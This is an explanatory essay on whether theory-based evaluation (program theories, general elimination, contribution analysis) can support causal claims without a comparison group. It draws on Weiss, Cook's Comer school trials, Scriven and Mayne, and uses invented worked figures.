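# Whether theory-based evaluation can support causal claims without a comparison group

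## What theory-based evaluation does and what a counterfactual is

Theory-based evaluation is a way of judging social programs, policies and grants. The evaluator writes down how a program should produce its results, then gathers evidence on whether each step took place. Many evaluators also want to conclude that the program caused the results. Whether that conclusion is justified is disputed, because often nobody has measured what happens to similar people who go without the program. The dispute developed in anti-poverty work, but it matters to any funder who backs a few dissimilar projects and cannot hand out money by lottery. Funders of AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, are usually in that position.

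### A program theory and how to test one

Evaluators call the account of how a program's activities lead to its results a program theory, or a theory of change. The sequence of steps inside it, from activities through intermediate outcomes to the final outcome, is the causal chain. Carol Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), explains the idea with a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. The sponsors want them in steady work, so they offer lessons in a trade and in habits such as arriving on time. Between the course and the steady job Weiss lists fifteen small steps, and each is an assumption that could turn out false. A shortened version of her chain, with the kind of evidence an evaluator might collect, looks like this:

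| Step | Possible evidence | How it could break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young people hear of the course and sign up | Enrolment records, a neighborhood survey | Recruitment fails |
| They attend, and the teaching is good | Registers, classroom visits | Many drop out or come erratically |
| They learn the skills and habits | Tests before and after | They sit through the lessons and learn little |
| Local employers hire them | Applications, interviews with employers | The skills do not match the jobs on offer |
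| They stay in work | Payroll records a year later | They leave after a few weeks |

The evaluator follows the chain to find where it breaks. If the trainees finish the course but no employer wants their trade, the sponsors learn that the teaching was fine and the choice of trade was wrong. They learn this without waiting years for employment figures. Some links need no new test because other researchers have already established them. Weiss notes that evaluators of anti-smoking campaigns check whether people quit, but don't measure the health benefits of quitting.

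A broken link does not always mean that the program failed, because a program can work by several routes. A counselor may help a young woman by giving her insight into her situation, serving as a role model, or telling her where the jobs are. Weiss advises evaluators to follow several routes at once and to drop one only when the evidence shows that its effects have stopped.

The table also mixes two kinds of check. An attendance register can show that the sponsors ran the course as planned, but not that learning punctuality kept anyone in a job. In a 1997 article that the blog post *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* quotes, Weiss called the first matter implementation theory and the second programmatic theory, which concerns how participants respond to what they receive. The European Commission's *Theory-Based Evaluation*, a guide for evaluators of EU spending, makes a similar distinction.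 A mechanism, the process by which a cause brings about its effect, lies in people's beliefs, desires and choices, and a diagram of inputs and outputs may leave it out.

### From a textbook section to the neighborhood initiatives

Weiss first urged evaluators to use a program's own assumptions as their framework in a section of her 1972 textbook. She recalled in The Evaluation Exchange, a Harvard periodical, that nothing seemed to happen for a while. An opportunity to use the method came two decades later, when American foundations were funding comprehensive community initiatives. Residents helped run these programs, which tried to improve a poor neighborhood's schools, health care, housing and job market all at once. The funding was modest, about half a million dollars per community per year.

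Evaluators of such initiatives had little to compare them with. The sponsors hoped to change the whole neighborhood, which left no untouched group inside it, and each community developed its own plan as it went along. In 1995 James Connell, Anne Kubisch, Lisbeth Schorr and Weiss edited a volume on the problem, *New Approaches to Evaluating Community Initiatives*. In her essay there, Weiss offered theory-based evaluation "in lieu of standard evaluation methods". She wrote that tracking the small steps makes it more plausible that the results come from the program and not from outside events, but that it was too early for grand promises because so few large studies had been done. She went further in The Evaluation Exchange, writing that where random assignment is impossible, evaluators who show that each expected step occurred can claim "a reasonable approximation of causal explanation".

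Connell and Kubisch, in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach* (1998), turned this into a standard of proof. They wanted everyone with a stake in an initiative to agree beforehand on which results would count as its doing. Audiences should then accept that it worked if four things hold:

- a plausible and well-specified theory described the steps in advance;
- staff carried out the activities at the expected level;
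- the early, intermediate and long-term outcomes changed by as much as the theory predicted;
- no obvious and pervasive shift in the surroundings could otherwise account for the whole sequence.

They conceded that the most skeptical researchers would probably not be satisfied, but argued that nobody could feasibly assign communities at random. That obstacle is real for a foundation with a handful of neighborhoods, but the claim is too strong in general. David Murray, drawing lessons from the Minnesota Heart Health Program, a community trial that ran from 1980 to 1993, tells planners to randomize communities if they have enough of them.

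The method has since spread well beyond neighborhoods. Ten years after Weiss's 1997 article, Patricia Rogers found in *Theory-Based Evaluation* that program theory was commonplace but often used simplistically.

An evaluator can verify the first three conditions by watching the program, but to verify the fourth, she has to judge what the neighborhood would have looked like without the initiative.

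### The missing half of Y(1) − Y(0)

Let Y stand for the outcome of interest, say whether a young woman has a job a year from now. Y(1) is that outcome if she takes the course and Y(0) is the outcome if she does not. The effect of the course on her is the difference:

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Once she has taken the course, an evaluator can observe her Y(1) but never her Y(0). Y(0) is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the program. The textbook chapter *Impact evaluation basics* illustrates this with a Mr. Unfortunate who has swallowed a red pill. Nobody can go back and observe him without it. All the evidence in the table above is also about Y(1). It records in detail what happened to people who took the course, but drawing any conclusion about Y(0) from it requires a further argument.

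The usual remedy is a comparison group, people without the program whose outcomes stand in for the missing ones. Random assignment is the cleanest way to form one. Suppose 400 people apply and a lottery admits 200. The two groups then differ only by chance in motivation, family circumstances and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. The average outcome of those not admitted therefore estimates the average Y(0) of those admitted, and subtracting it from the average outcome of those admitted estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0). The evaluator must be able to trace the people in both groups, and the course must not change the prospects of those not admitted, as it would if trainees took jobs that the others would have had.

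Without the lottery, people choose the program or its staff choose them, and the groups may have differed from the start. This is selection bias. Some invented figures show how far it can mislead. None of the trainees had a job on entry and 60 in 100 have one a year later. Among young people in the same district who never applied, the figure is 40 in 100. But the applicants were keener to work than their neighbors, and 54 in 100 of them would have found jobs anyway. The observed gap then splits into two parts:

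60 − 40 = (60 − 54) + (54 − 40)

The first bracket is the effect on the trainees (6 points), and the second is selection (14 points). An evaluator who compares trainees with non-applicants reports an effect of 20 points, and one who only compares trainees before and after the course reports 60. Selection can also make the estimate too low, so a course that recruits the people with the worst prospects may look useless, or even harmful, when it helps.

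Evaluators who cannot randomize try to build a comparison group that resembles the participants. The National Academies' *Randomized and Observational Approaches* describes the aim as making the group as similar as possible on confounding factors, the traits that influence both who takes part and how they fare. But evaluators can match people only on traits they have measured, and they rarely have data on eagerness to work. Howard White, an evaluation economist who also favors testing program theories, argued in a 2009 paper that any assessment of attribution has to deal with selection bias. According to the research service GSDRC's summary of the paper, he considered randomized trials often the most effective way to do this.

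An effect of 6 points is about what a good program achieves. Weiss herself cites the San Diego welfare-to-work program, which policy circles hailed as a great success because about 6 percent more of the participants than of a control group had jobs after two years. Part of that difference had faded by the fifth year. Without the control group, nobody could have distinguished an effect this size from the ordinary movement of people into work.

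Connell and Kubisch responded that experimentalists need a solid counterfactual because most social programs change so little. Community initiatives aim to transform a neighborhood, and the larger the change, they argued, the less airtight the counterfactual has to be. This is partly right, but the change must be large relative to what would have happened anyway. Employment among school-leavers, for example, rises steeply over a year even without a program. The argument also applies only to changes that have occurred, however ambitious the initiative.

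### Questions that the dispute runs together

*Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations* (2012), which Elliot Stern and five colleagues wrote for Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), separates three meanings of "Did it work?": whether the program made a difference, how large its net impact was, and how it made the difference. The randomized trial of the training course estimates the size of the impact, and with it whether there was any difference on average. It may not show how the course made that difference. Perhaps the lessons taught nothing and employers were simply impressed by the certificate. Evidence on the causal chain might reveal the certificate's role without showing whether the course got 2 people in 100 into work or 20.

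Stern and his colleagues think most development programs work only in combination with other factors, such as capable institutions or a favorable economy, so they prefer to ask whether the program made a difference. A positive answer is a contribution claim, meaning that the program was one of the causes of the outcome, with no estimate of how much it added. Many defenders of theory-based evaluation want to establish only this and have not promised the effect size a critic might demand. But a contribution claim may be of little use to a funder who must choose between two programs.

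A perfect trial can show what a course does for applicants on average, but not whether it got a particular trainee her job. In the same example, 60 in 100 are employed with the course and 54 without. If the course harmed nobody, 6 of the 60 employed trainees owe it their jobs. But the figures would be the same if the course led to jobs for 46 people who would otherwise have had none and kept 40 others from getting jobs they would otherwise have had, since 46 − 40 is also 6. The share of employed trainees who owe their jobs to the course could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 77 percent. The trial's figures do not rule out the upper end, which is far-fetched only because of what people know about how training courses work.

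When there is only one case, or a few, evaluators can ask only single-case questions. Howard White and Phillips (2012) call an evaluation small-n when it has too few units for a statistical comparison of groups with and without the program. Their examples include capacity building in a single organization, a lobbying campaign and a national tariff reform. Several small-n methods start from an outcome that has already occurred and work back to its causes. TASO's *Impact evaluation with small cohorts*, guidance from a British body that studies access to higher education, warns that many small-n methods address different impact questions from those addressed by the standard methods of trials and matched groups.

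### Counterfactuals without comparison groups

An evaluation without a comparison group can still have a counterfactual, because evaluators can reason about what would have happened even if they cannot observe a group to whom it did happen. The European Commission guide recommends this when no other design is possible, and its model is Robert Fogel's 1964 study of the American railroads. Fogel estimated what transport would have cost in 1890 if the United States had never built railroads and had moved its goods by wagon, canal and river. He found that the railroads accounted for only about 7 percent of that year's GDP, because a larger canal system could have carried much of their freight.

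The guide also suggests asking people what they would have done without a policy, or asking experts what would have happened without the program. It says evaluators should not ask the experts what the program's impact was. White himself has worked this way. White and Phillips report that he rejected cross-country regressions for studying the effect of aid on whole economies and instead constructed counterfactual national and government accounts.

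Some defenders of theory-based evaluation reject the comparison group but accept that a causal claim depends on what would have happened without the program. They propose to establish this by argument, for instance by ruling out rival explanations in which the program made no difference to the outcome, or a smaller one. Contribution analysis and general elimination are two such procedures. Experimentalists such as the psychologist Thomas Cook doubt that argument is enough. Other defenders question the counterfactual itself. TASO's *How do small n impact evaluations work?* says small-n methods draw on different understandings of causation from those behind traditional counterfactual evaluation.

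Researchers who do without a comparison group but keep the counterfactual still have to estimate Y(0), and others can check that estimate. For example, anyone who doubts Fogel's 7 percent can examine how far the canals could have reached. Researchers who also give up the counterfactual have to explain what "caused" means when a trainee learns a trade, uses it to get a job, and would have found an equally good job without the course.

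## The experimentalist case against it

An evaluator who observes only the trainees must still estimate Y(0), their outcomes without the training, and experimentalists doubt that a program theory is enough to do so. In *Randomized Experiments in Education* (2002), Thomas Cook holds that theory-based evaluation is a useful complement to a randomized experiment but cannot replace one. He had taken the same position two years earlier in an essay on the "false choice" between theory-based evaluation and experiments.

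Cook attacks an ambitious version of the method, in which the evaluator studies only the group that received the program, treats a close match between predicted and observed data as confirmation of the theory, and need not rule out any other explanation. If only the theory's early steps have happened so far, she can cite them as grounds for continuing the program. Some defenders ask for more, such as Connell and Kubisch, who also wanted evaluators to check for obvious changes in the surroundings.

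Cook knows the method from practice. He helped write down the theory of the School Development Program, which the Yale child psychiatrist James Comer devised for city schools serving minority pupils, and he later led two trials of the program. According to *Comer's School Development Program*, an entry on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates programs, each school sets up three teams: one to plan improvements, one to support pupils with special needs and one to involve parents. The adults agree to cooperate, solve problems without assigning blame and decide by consensus. This should improve relationships and the social climate, which should let the school concentrate on academic work. Behavior and test scores should then improve.

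### Five difficulties with program theories

Two people can write down the theory of the same program differently. When Cook worked with Comer on Comer's theory, he found that parts of it were not explicit and could be spelled out in several ways. One version might have the social climate improve first and academic work follow, while another might have both improve side by side. If scores rise while the climate stays flat, that result contradicts the first version but shows only that the second is incomplete. An evaluator who has not committed to one version can therefore usually find one that fits the results.

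Most program theories are also too linear. They seldom include feedback or outside conditions that strengthen or weaken a step. In a school, for example, rising scores may bring in more parents, who improve the climate, which raises scores further. Cook calls the usual diagrams "a little bit too neat for our chaotic world". Weiss's advice to follow several routes at once answers part of this complaint, but it doesn't account for feedback.

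Few theories specify how long each step should take. If test scores have not moved after two years, the theory may be wrong, or this step may take four years. Without a timetable, the evaluator cannot tell which, and a defender of the program can always ask for more time. That request may be justified, since in Cook's Chicago trial, perceptions of the academic climate did not improve relative to the control schools until the last two years of the study.

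A failed prediction may also reflect bad measurement. Pupils who answer a questionnaire about their school's climate may be thinking of one teacher they like. Cook accepts that careful researchers can reduce this problem with more reliable measures, so it is the easiest of the five difficulties to repair.

The last difficulty is that many models usually fit the same data. Suppose that across a set of schools the social climate correlates with pupils' effort at 0.6, effort correlates with test scores at 0.5, and climate correlates with scores at 0.3. If the relationships are linear, these figures fit a chain in which a good climate makes pupils work harder and hard work raises scores, because the correlation between the two ends of such a chain is the product of the links:

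0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The figures fit the reverse chain equally well, with high scores encouraging effort and effort improving the climate. They also fit the possibility that pupils work harder for some outside reason and their effort improves both the climate and the scores. Measurements over time help rule out the reverse chain, since scores cannot improve a climate that changed a year earlier. But they don't exclude an unrecorded event, such as the arrival of a principal who first improves the climate and later the teaching. Cook therefore trusts such modeling more when researchers test several competing models rather than only their own.

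Experimenters also have to deal with theories that can be adjusted to fit unfavorable results. Cook describes how advocates of a program respond to a negative trial by suggesting that another outcome measure or another group of pupils would have shown the benefit. Further trials can test each suggestion until the remaining ones are too narrow to matter. But assigning participants by lottery lets researchers estimate what a program achieved even if its theory is vague or false. An evaluator who relies on the theory for her causal conclusion has no such independent estimate.

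### Steps that would have happened anyway

Suppose an evaluator overcomes all five difficulties. She has a single explicit theory that includes feedback and dates for each step, her measures are good, and rival models fit the data worse. Every predicted step occurs on time. Cook thinks she still faces the biggest problem, which is that her data don't show whether the steps and the result would have occurred for these pupils without the program.

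Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, take three conditions for a causal relationship from John Stuart Mill: the cause comes before the effect, the two are related, and no other plausible explanation of the effect can be found. A study of only schools with the program can establish that the program came before the effect. It offers weak evidence that the two are related, because the evaluator can compare only earlier years with later ones. Whether it meets the third condition depends entirely on what else was happening in those years.

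In education, other things usually change while a program is running. Cook observed that people who design reforms often draw on ideas only slightly ahead of the professional mainstream. During a study, the mainstream catches up, and schools outside the program start doing similar things. An evaluator who visited only the program schools would see planning teams form, parents come in and relationships improve, all as predicted. She would not see that schools across the district were changing in the same direction.

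Cook also cites research that compared the results of experiments with those of non-randomized studies, most of which used a comparison group or statistical adjustment. The estimated effects often differed. If researchers can misjudge Y(0) even when they observe untreated people, an estimate based on argument alone deserves at least as much suspicion.

Cook overstates his conclusion, however. He writes that without a counterfactual it is impossible to decide whether the program produced the data. But earlier in the paper, when discussing case studies, he grants that hard thought and non-experimental evidence can remove some uncertainty about causes, and occasionally all of it, though it is usually very difficult to know when that has happened. The earlier claim is more defensible because an evaluator without a comparison group can be right about the cause, even if it is hard for anyone to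 know that she is.

### Confirmation bias, hindsight and weak rivals

Three common charges against theory-based evaluation follow from these points. One is that it invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. The evaluator starts with a list of things to look for, drawn up with people who believe in the program, and the procedure Cook describes doesn't require her to look for anything else. Sometimes she believes in the program herself. Weiss's 1997 article gave two common reasons for adopting a theory-based approach, and one was that the evaluator had also developed the program. Experimenters have hopes too, but a control group gives them results that can contradict those hopes.

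Another charge is that evaluators draw the diagram of their theory after the fact. If a theory can be spelled out in several ways, evaluators can choose a version once the data are in, and the published diagram does not show when it was drawn. In *Theory based evaluation in practice*, Birckmayer and Weiss (2000) found that six theory-based evaluations did not always make clear how their data related to the theory. Connell and Kubisch's rule that everyone agree on the theory in advance is a good answer to this charge, but it does not supply the missing Y(0), the outcome without the program.

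Critics also object that if a match between prediction and data is enough, the evaluator may never state a rival explanation, or may state only one that is easy to dismiss. The early evidence for Comer's program did not come from theory-based evaluations, but it shows how much rival explanations can matter. In Education Next's *Sciencephobia*, Cook recalls that a federal education law cited the program as proven when its support consisted of testimony and about a dozen weak studies by the program's own staff. In the most-cited study, a court had ordered the schools to adopt the program and cut class sizes by 40 percent at the same time. Rising scores would fit Comer's theory, but smaller classes alone could have raised them.

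Readers could easily miss the rival if they did not look for it. *The Comer Program*, an article from the American educators' association ASCD, called the program successful and listed gains in achievement, behavior, attendance and mental health. It cited several works for these gains, including the 1991 paper by Cook, Comer and others, subtitled "A theoretical analysis".

In *Evaluation Models* (2001), Daniel Stufflebeam reviewed the evaluation methods then in use and judged only nine worth continuing. He objected to theory-based evaluation on practical grounds, writing in a passage Rogers quotes that "doing it right is usually not feasible" and that failed attempts can do harm. A sound program theory may require separate research, which an evaluator with a fixed budget and a deadline can seldom do. The evaluator is likely to write down the staff's assumptions instead. Weiss had found many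 such theories simplistic or plainly wrong, and ten years later Rogers still saw health campaigns built on the discredited idea that better knowledge changes attitudes and then behavior.

Rogers nevertheless disagrees with Stufflebeam. She points to a center at Johns Hopkins University that replaced that model with a better one, and to researchers who compared four theories of health behavior. These examples show that good work is possible. But they come from health communication, where evaluators could choose among several established theories, so they do little to refute a claim about what "usually" happens.

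### Signed causes

Cook considers an alternative to a comparison group that the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed in 1976. Evaluators would look for signed causes by predicting a pattern across several outcomes so distinctive that only the program could have produced it. The idea later grew into the procedure of general elimination. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, quotes Scriven's remark that "each cause has a set of footprints", meaning the events or conditions that must be present whenever that cause has been at work. The set is short if the cause is close to its effect and long if it is remote.

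If a welding course teaches an odd sequence of steps that no other course uses, a graduate who later welds in that sequence almost certainly learned it there. This inference is sound without a control group because someone knows how other welders are taught.

Cook thinks evaluators usually lack that knowledge. He argues that identifying signed causes requires well-validated theory and high-quality measurement. An evaluator can call a pattern unique only if she knows what patterns other likely causes would have left, and she can recognize it only if her measures are good enough to distinguish it from similar ones. A detective can learn such patterns from many earlier burglaries, including those by other burglars. Comer's program is expected to produce a friendlier school and higher scores, but a new principal or smaller classes could also produce both. Cook concludes that at least one comparison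 group, preferably formed at random, is a better safeguard.

Even a clear signature may be evidence for only part of the causal chain. The odd sequence proves that the welder learned from the course, but an employer might have hired her even if she had used a different one.

### Two trials of Comer's program

Cook's own evaluations tested Comer's theory inside a randomized comparison. Cook, Habib and colleagues (1999), in *Comer's School Development Program in Prince George's County, Maryland*, studied a district where scholars advising the program's funder had insisted on random assignment. The district sponsored the lottery, and its principals had no choice about taking part. Cook, Robert Murphy and David Hunt (2000), in *Comer's School Development Program in Chicago*, studied schools whose principals had applied for the program and agreed in advance to accept the outcome of a coin toss.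 The researchers paid schools to take part in the measurements and promised the control schools first access to the program afterwards.

| | Prince George's County | Chicago |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schools analyzed | 23 middle schools, 10 of them controls | 10 program and 9 control schools, grades 5 to 8 |
| Pupils | More than 12,000 | 10,306 surveyed at least once; 1,685 followed for three or four years |
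| Implementation | Better than controls on some central elements, but not on most | More elements than in controls, but not all |
| Reading and math | No more change than in controls | About 3 percentile points more gain than in controls |
| Other outcomes | No more change than in controls | Less acting out and better control of anger; no benefit to mental health |

In Prince George's County, Cook and colleagues analyzed how program processes related to pupils' outcomes without relying on the lottery. They found that Comer's theory might well be right in many of its predictions about psychological and social changes, though not about achievement. Yet pupils in the program schools changed no more than pupils in the control schools. A reader who saw only the first analysis could easily have believed the program was working.

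The researchers thought weak implementation probably explained the missing effect. The program theory was useful here because, without measures of what the schools had actually done, a sponsor might have concluded that Comer's idea was wrong when schools had hardly tried it. A defender of theory-based evaluation can fairly add that careful visits to the program schools, without visits to comparison schools, might have revealed the weak implementation.

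Success in Chicago would have been harder to see from the program schools alone, because the 3 points are the difference between their gain and that of the control schools. Events there also followed the order in Comer's theory. Pupils' ratings of the social climate improved soon after the program began, and the academic climate improved later. To explain the gains in scores and behavior, Cook, Murphy and Hunt combined these measurements with an ethnography, a close observational study of life in the program schools.

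The lottery supports only part of such an explanation. Since chance decided which schools got the program, a comparison of the two groups gives an unbiased estimate of its effect on each later step, including the school climate. But chance did not decide which program schools then improved their climate. Suppose, with invented figures, that scores rose by 8 points in the program schools where the climate improved and by 2 points in the others. If the improving schools had abler principals, who would have added 5 of those points anyway, the gap divides as follows:

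8 − 2 = 1 + 5

Only 1 point is the effect of the better climate, and the other 5 are due to selection. Cook thinks analyses of this second link are still worth doing if researchers label them as more tentative than the comparison between groups. The same caution applies to the finding in Prince George's County that achievement rose in schools with a more explicit academic focus, because those schools may have differed in other ways.

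### What Cook concedes

Cook wants experiments to include theory. Cook and Shadish (1994) wrote in *Social Experiments* that experiments aim to describe the consequences of an intervention, not to explain how or why they occur. An experiment does not logically require a theory of the program, but Cook and Shadish considered experiments better if they had one or measured the processes between the program and its outcomes. By 2002 Cook was calling for an end to "black box" experiments, which record only who got the program and how they fared. He wanted researchers to measure implementation and the intermediate steps, and to do qualitative work in both program and control schools.

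He also denies that random assignment is a "gold standard". It makes groups equivalent only in probability, and only at the start. Schools may then drop out, or control schools may adopt parts of the program, and the measures that protect a causal conclusion often make it harder to generalize. His own trials had these faults:

- In Chicago one control school left just after the coin toss, and three program schools abandoned the program when new principals arrived. Cook counts these four losses among 24 schools, while CrimeSolutions counts five.
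- Four of the 24 had begun the program in a pilot year, and CrimeSolutions describes random assignment only for the other twenty.
- Pupils in the Chicago program schools started with lower reading and math scores than those in the control schools.
- In Prince George's County three of the ten control schools borrowed parts of the program, one of them because a program principal was married to a teacher there. None of the three borrowed its most central elements.

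Randomized results also require interpretation. In 2015 CrimeSolutions reviewed both trials and rated the program "No Effects". Six years later it reviewed the same data from the Chicago study with a revised scoring instrument and changed the rating to "Promising".

After these admissions, Cook still defends random assignment as better than the alternatives. He argues that it gives the most logically sound estimate of the counterfactual, almost certainly needs fewer studies to do so, and convinces more researchers. He recommends it where it is possible. In schools, that is most often when a program is short, demand exceeds the available places, and the groups cannot easily communicate.

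When researchers cannot randomize, Cook accepts other approximations to the counterfactual, some of which need no comparison group. An evaluator can measure the outcome many times before the program starts and check whether the trend changes afterward. She can also check whether outcomes that the program should not affect change too. Both designs require suitable measurements, and a lobbying campaign that ends in a single vote may have no earlier trend or second outcome to measure.

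## The case for inferring causes from mechanisms

Defenders of theory-based evaluation think an evaluator can often establish what caused an outcome without a comparison group. In their view, a cause brings about its effect through a process that leaves traces, and someone who knows the traces can work back to the cause. A pathologist can often establish what killed a patient by examining a single body, and defenders think an evaluator of a lobbying campaign can often explain a single vote in the same way.

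Scriven (2008), in *A Summative Evaluation of RCT Methodology*, argues that people often see causes at work. A cook sees the hot pan fry the egg, and drivers know that they slowed the car by braking. A witness who testifies that she saw the defendant hit the victim is making a causal claim, and courts accept it without an experiment. When nobody saw the cause, as in an autopsy, an expert infers it from what she can observe. Scriven thinks the benefit of some aid programs, such as those that give food or shelter to people who need it immediately, is as easy to establish as the claim that mortar shells killed fifty soldiers.

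Picciotto (2012), in *Experimentalism and development evaluation*, argues that geologists, astronomers and epidemiologists establish causes without randomized trials. Courts rely on investigators and rules of evidence when they decide to jail people or, in some countries, execute them.

These examples show that a cause can be established without an experiment. But in most of them, everyone already knows what would have happened without the cause, which is Y(0) in the notation of the training example. The egg would have stayed raw, and the fifty soldiers would not all have died that week of something else. When a young woman finishes a course and finds a job, it is harder to tell whether the course was the cause, because many of her neighbors find jobs without taking one.

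Scriven also cites the discovery that smoking causes lung cancer, which researchers made without a randomized trial on people. Their success is a good argument against requiring randomization, but because they compared smokers with non-smokers, it doesn't support doing without a comparison group.

### Striking out the possible causes

For less obvious cases, Scriven proposes the general elimination method, which grew out of his earlier idea of signed causes. He assumes that every event above the atomic scale has a cause. The evaluator lists every possible cause of that kind of outcome and writes down each one's modus operandi, the set of traces it would have left. She then searches the case for these traces, rules out every cause whose traces are incomplete, and concludes that whatever remains produced the outcome. If two remain, she counts both as causes.

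Scriven used the method to evaluate aid from the charity Heifer and from Gates to extremely poor farmers in East Africa. The farmers' welfare had improved substantially after the aid arrived, and the improvement had lasted a few years. He describes checking for more than a dozen other possible causes. The table below shows four of them for a hypothetical case in which the aid was a dairy cow for each family. The traces and findings are invented.

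| Possible cause | Trace it would leave | Finding | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The aid | Families still have the cow and sell its milk | They do | Keep |
| Money from relatives working elsewhere | Payments to the families whose welfare improved | Few receive any | Strike out |
| A government program | Funds or officials reaching the village | None came | Strike out |
| Good weather | Rainfall above normal in those years | It was average | Strike out |
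| Higher milk prices | A price rise before incomes rose | Prices rose by a fifth | Keep |

The aid and the price of milk both remain as possible causes, so the evaluator concludes that they acted together. Scriven gives no rule for dividing the gain between them, although simple accounting sometimes helps. If a family that used to sell no milk now earns $240 a year from it, and the same milk would have brought in $200 at the old price, the price rise accounts for $40 of the income. Without the cow, however, the family would have gained nothing from the price rise.

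This procedure improves on the one Cook attacked, which doesn't require the evaluator to consider rival causes. It also requires no statistics, and a reader who disagrees can point to the row she disputes. But the result depends on the list being complete. Scriven notes that every detective knows the usual motives for murder and every competent mechanic knows the usual causes of brake failure. When the effect is new, he says, investigators may not be sure that the list is complete, so they work with what they have and extend it when necessary. Until the list includes the true cause, the evaluator will credit whichever listed cause survives.

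A missing trace is also weak evidence if the evaluator could easily have overlooked it. Relatives may bring cash home in person, and a family that hopes for more aid has a reason not to mention it. Several small influences may together account for most of the change, even if each leaves a trace too faint to notice.

Scriven concedes that benefits are harder to establish when they are small, slow or impossible to observe in individual cases, and that a randomized trial may be appropriate for some programs with such benefits. He suspects that other designs do better for most of these programs, but admits that nobody has counted. The training course that raises employment by 6 points is one such program, as are many of those that funders most need help judging.

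He also argues that every causal inference, including one drawn from a trial, works by eliminating alternative explanations. Experimentalists can accept this and use it to argue for random assignment, which guards even against differences that nobody thought to list. An evaluator working from a table of alternative explanations can rule out only those she has included.

### Building a contribution story

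John Mayne, who had worked in Canada's Office of the Auditor General, designed contribution analysis for managers who cannot run an experiment. He set out six steps in a 2008 brief, ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, written for an initiative that supports agricultural research:

1. State the causal question, decide how much confidence the users of the answer need, and name the other influences on the outcome. If the program is too small to have made an important contribution, reconsider whether to go on.
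2. Write down the program theory, with the assumptions and risks behind each link.
3. Gather existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and the other influences.
4. Assemble the "contribution story" and look for its weak links.
5. Collect new evidence where the story is weak.
6. Revise the story, and return to step 4 if necessary.

Mayne's example is a program that trains agricultural research organizations to plan and evaluate their work. One link in the program's theory assumes that, with hands-on help, the organizations will try the new approaches. Mayne lists the risk that they will adopt them only partially, to show donors that they are interested. An evaluator who has written down this risk knows that a new planning manual proves little and that she should find out whether anybody uses it.

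Mayne thinks a contribution claim is justified if the theory is plausible and at least some of the key people accept it, if staff carried out the activities, and if the expected chain of results occurred. The evaluator must also have assessed other influences, and either shown that they made no significant contribution or acknowledged how much they contributed. These conditions closely resemble those Connell and Kubisch had published ten years earlier, except that Mayne does not require outcomes to change by as much as the theory predicted. According to *Contribution Analysis Applied* (Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire, 2011), he later added the criterion that the evaluator disprove alternative explanations.

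How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on how far along the causal chain her claim extends. In a vaccination program, she may only have to confirm that people received the vaccine, because earlier programs have established that the vaccine immunizes people. For a program that changes how an organization works, she should show that the organization changed and that the program influenced the change. If nobody has established what follows from such a change, she also needs evidence on the later steps, where the program has less influence and other factors have more.

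Mayne's claims for contribution analysis grew stronger over time. Dybdal and colleagues report that in 1999 and 2001 he still regarded experiments as the best way to establish attribution. By 2011 he argued that other approaches could be valid, and he wrote that contribution analysis "does not involve a counterfactual-based argument". He also observed that few published studies had applied the method systematically, so little practical experience supported the stronger claim.

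The condition about other influences matters most for the dispute because it is the only one that concerns what would have happened without the program. Mayne also asks the least of evaluators on this condition. In the ILAC brief, he calls primary research on outside factors unrealistic and asks only for reasonable efforts to gather available information and opinions. An evaluator could follow his steps conscientiously and end up with detailed evidence on what the program did but only a few paragraphs of opinion about other influences. In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, Mayne (2019) went further and argued that outside factors play only a limited role in reaching a contribution claim. He also treated stakeholders' opinions about the contribution as not central, and relied instead on robust program theories and causal narratives.

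Two other methods belong to this family. Realist evaluation looks for the reasoning that leads people to respond to a program and the circumstances in which they do so. Process tracing tests whether a proposed mechanism explains the outcome of a single case.

### Causes that make no difference

Mayne and Scriven can do without the counterfactual only if something can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. Scriven argues that this is common. In his example, a baseball player, Jaime Cortez, makes an easy catch while a teammate stands behind him, ready to take the ball if he misses. The batter would have been out either way, but people would still say that Cortez's catch put him out.

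Some philosophers answer that Cortez did make a difference, because without him the catch would have come a moment later. Scriven replies that it is easy to construct cases in which the backup would have produced the same effect at the same time. The example therefore separates two ideas that people usually express with one word. A cause can produce an outcome, meaning that a process runs from one to the other, and it can make a difference, meaning that the outcome would not have occurred without it. Cortez produced the catch but did not make a difference to whether it occurred.

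Mayne (2012), in *Making causal claims*, offers a definition that fits such cases. A program is a contributory cause if it was a necessary part of a package of factors that were together sufficient for the result. Take a trainee who learns welding on a course and is hired at a shipyard. Her cousin would have given her an equally good job if the shipyard had turned her down. She has a job if either of two packages is complete:

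(course *and* shipyard vacancy) *or* (cousin's offer *and* her acceptance)

Only the first package was complete, and the vacancy would have been no use to her without the course. The course therefore helped to cause her employment on Mayne's definition. But if she had not taken the course, she would have accepted her cousin's offer and completed the second package. If we code a job as 1 and no job as 0, her outcomes with the course, Y(1), and without it, Y(0), are both 1, so the effect of the course on her employment is 1 − 1 = 0.

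To find out which package was complete, an evaluator has to trace events, for instance by reading the trainee's applications and talking to the shipyard, because a randomized trial would not show it. Defenders of mechanisms are right that theirs is the relevant evidence for explaining how a particular outcome came about.

A funder usually also wants to know whether an intervention made a difference. Scriven summarizes the experimentalists' appeal to funders as a call to support interventions "that really matter", the ones without which the results would not have occurred. He rejects this as an account of what causes are, and the baseball example supports him, but that is no reason for funders to stop asking. If every trainee had such a cousin, the course would produce jobs without adding to the number trainees would have had anyway, and the money would have done more good elsewhere. Some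 legal scholars likewise hold that a defendant's wrongdoing can be a cause of an injury, but that he owes no compensation if the victim would have suffered the same injury anyway.

The elimination method can mislead a funder when a trainee gets a job through a course but would otherwise have been hired by a cousin. Because the cousin never hired the trainee, he left no payslip, contract or entry in the trainee's work history. An evaluator who rules out causes that left no trace will correctly conclude that he did not produce the outcome. But she will miss that the course made no difference, unless she asks the counterfactual question of what the trainee would have done without it.

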